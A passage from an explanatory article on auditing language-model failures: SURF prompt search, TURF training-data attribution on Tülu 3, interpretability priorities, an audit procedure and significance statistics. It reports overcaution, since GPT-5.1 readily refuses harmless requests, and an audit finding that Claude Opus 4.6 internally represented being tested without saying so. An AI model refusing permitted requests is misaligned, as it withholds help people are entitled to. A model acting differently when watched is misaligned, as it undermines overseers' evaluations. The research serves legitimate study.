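The table covers only 75 prompts, which the search selected for bad answers from the 27,000 to 81,000 that an experiment tries with typical settings, so its figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF can readily find harmless requests that the model refuses, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 may mean that the search missed that model's weak spots. SURF can find regions with a high error rate but doesn't measure their coverage.

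To check that the failures weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing a near-copy. The way prompts were selected probably explains much of the difference, because SURF searches for prompts with strong triggers, while the best models' failures on that exam were mostly rare slips.

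### Tracing a failure to the training data

Murray and colleagues also built a tool called TURF to explain the failures. It needs the model's training data, so they used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is published. A language model first writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training response. TURF then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters with k-means. Given a failure, it finds the attribute of the bad answer that best captures the problem and retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data. It then looks at the prompts paired with those responses. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster is most common among them.

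TURF therefore clusters descriptions of single attributes, whereas an ordinary audit clusters whole tasks. This avoids much of the averaging problem. A formally worded question about poetry and one about code have little in common overall, but their descriptions of formal wording will be close together.

In one case, Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. TURF linked this to formal language, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. That count is only suggestive by itself, because it could partly reflect how common formal language is throughout the data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single collection of coding tasks.

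Experiments that change one thing at a time are stronger evidence. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, was hardly affected. Because the underlying problems stayed the same, differences in topic or difficulty can't explain the result.

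Tülu 3 often denied true statements about inventors, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in the same format. To test whether these examples caused the denials, researchers trained models with fewer of them or with added examples of true claims. These models denied true statements less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

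### What interpretability tools can be relied on for

The large laboratories have also moved towards specific uses of interpretability. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

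Lindsey describes two practical needs. The first is to monitor what models compute internally, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The second is to investigate incidents in which a model has already misbehaved, often to learn what the model was considering or which part of the context influenced it. Both are narrower than listing everything a model represents. Lindsey also writes that internal monitoring needs to be improved and evaluated as well as deployed. None of this justifies concluding that a model is safe because a tool found nothing.

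Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show how such tools can contribute to an audit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. An audit using this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed the audit's findings using independent methods.

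Such confirmation is necessary because training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description, like an SAE, could also omit a property that accounts for little of the activation without making the reconstruction much worse. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent a property just because the text doesn't mention it.

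OpenAI has used SAE features to explain known misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activations had changed most. This is easier than a general audit because the researchers already know which behaviour to explain and have a similar model without that behaviour.

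### An audit procedure

An auditor can combine attributes and clusters in five steps.

1. **Fix the attribute list before looking at the results.** It should include properties of the content, such as topic and required skills, and of the form, such as length, answer format and language. Human difficulty belongs on it if scores exist. The auditor should also decide where to divide each attribute into levels and which combinations to test. Anyone who chooses attributes after reading the errors will tend to pick ones that fit those errors by chance.

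2. **Measure errors by attribute and by cluster.** Both sets of groups should use the same tasks and the same answers, and the auditor should report the error rate, the coverage and the number of tasks for each group. It is worth reading some of the answers at this point to catch faulty grading.

3. **Test whether the embedding encodes each attribute, and how strongly.** A probe on unseen tasks, compared with word frequencies and the other controls described earlier, answers the first part. For an attribute with two levels, the share of variance is

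   p(1 − p) × ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / total variance

   where p is the share of tasks at one level and m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings of the two levels. For difficulty in the worked example, this is 0.25 × 4 / 181.25, or about 0.6%. The auditor should compare the result with shuffled labels, because even a random division of 200 tasks explains about 0.5% of the variance on average.

4. **Cluster again within each attribute level.** Clustering only the hard tasks prevents a difference between easy and hard ones from hiding a difference between topics, and can reveal a failure that needs both. The groups soon become small, however. Dividing 1,000 tasks into three levels of difficulty and 25 clusters leaves about 13 tasks in each group.

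5. **Confirm each finding on new data.** The auditor describes the suspected failure region, collects or writes new tasks that fit the description, and measures the error rate again. If possible, the auditor should also edit existing tasks to add or remove only the suspected attribute, as Murray and colleagues did with the style of the logic questions.

An auditor without access to the model's activations can carry out all five steps with a separate text embedder. The third step's findings then apply to the embedder rather than the audited model, but they are enough to explain why the embedder's clusters missed something.

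### How many tasks a finding needs

Suppose a model fails 35% of all tasks, as in the worked example, and an auditor finds a group of 50 tasks with an error rate of 60%. If the group's true error rate were 35%, the standard error of the measured rate would be

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 50) = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The measured rate is 25 points above 35%, which is 3.7 standard errors.

Whether this is convincing depends on how many groups the auditor checked. Suppose the auditor checked 25 clusters and 15 attribute levels, for a total of 40 groups. To keep the chance of any false alarm at no more than about 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 40, so each comparison has to meet a threshold of 0.125%. For a two-sided test, that means a difference of about 3.2 standard errors, and the group of 50 meets that threshold.

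The same error rate in a group of 15 does not.

| Tasks in the group | Errors | Standard error | Standard errors above 35% | Chance of at least this many errors at a true rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 6.7 points | 3.7 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 9 | 12.3 points | 2.0 | 4.2% |

An auditor who checked only this group of 15 might call the result significant. But among 40 separate groups of 15, all with a true error rate of 35%, between one and two on average would show at least nine errors by chance. To stay significant after the correction, a group of 15 needs at least 12 errors (80%).

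A strict significance threshold also makes auditors miss groups with high error rates. A group of 50 needs at least 30 errors to pass an exact test at the corrected threshold, and if its true error rate is 60%, it will have that many only about 56% of the time. A group of 100 with the same true rate will reach significance about 96% of the time. An auditor who finds no significant groups among small ones has therefore learned very little about whether any of them have high error rates.

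SAE features make this problem worse because there are so many of them. Correcting for 65,000 features raises the threshold to about 4.9 standard errors, and a feature with an error rate of 60% would need roughly 90 tasks to reach it. The correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap, but skipping it would produce thousands of false alarms.

Confirming findings on new data avoids most of the correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor can search freely in one half of the tasks, choose the three most promising groups, and test only those in the other half. The auditor then corrects for only three comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 2.4 standard errors. A measured error rate of 60% passes that threshold with about 21 new tasks. The new error rate is also a fairer estimate, because chance usually inflates the first error rate of groups selected for having many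 errors.

### When clusters and attributes disagree

The probe and variance results from the third step help the auditor choose among the possible explanations for a disagreement.

| Result | Likely explanation | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute reveals a gap, the clusters don't, and a probe can predict the attribute | The attribute has too little influence on distances | Stretch the attribute's direction, cluster again, and see whether the gap appears on new tasks |
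| The attribute reveals a gap, the clusters don't, and a probe can't predict the attribute | The embedding lacks the attribute or encodes it in a form the probe can't read | Try other layers, a more flexible probe and a different embedding |
| One cluster has a high error rate, but no attribute reveals a gap | The list lacks an attribute, the grading is faulty, or the result is due to chance | Read the answers, describe the cluster, and test new tasks that fit the description |
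| A cluster and an attribute both reveal a gap in largely the same tasks | One may only be standing in for the other | Compare error rates across clusters within each attribute level, and across levels within each cluster |
| Human difficulty reveals no gap, but the model's past results predict its failures | The model finds different things hard than people do | Test the prediction on new tasks, then look for attributes that distinguish the predicted failures |
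| Neither reveals a gap | The errors may be spread evenly, depend on a combination of attributes, or fall in a very small group | Test combinations, and look for tasks that similar models also fail |

When a cluster and an attribute show a performance gap on largely the same tasks, one may fully explain the other's gap, as difficulty did for the calculus problems. But if the model does much worse on hard calculus problems than on other hard problems, the failure region is hard calculus, which neither label describes accurately alone.

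When neither method finds anything, the auditor can still report how large a failure the tests could have missed. For example, if a model gets 7 of 100 geometry problems wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 3% to 14%. If the true rate were 14%, then by the earlier formula, a group with a 60% error rate could make up almost a quarter of the geometry problems.
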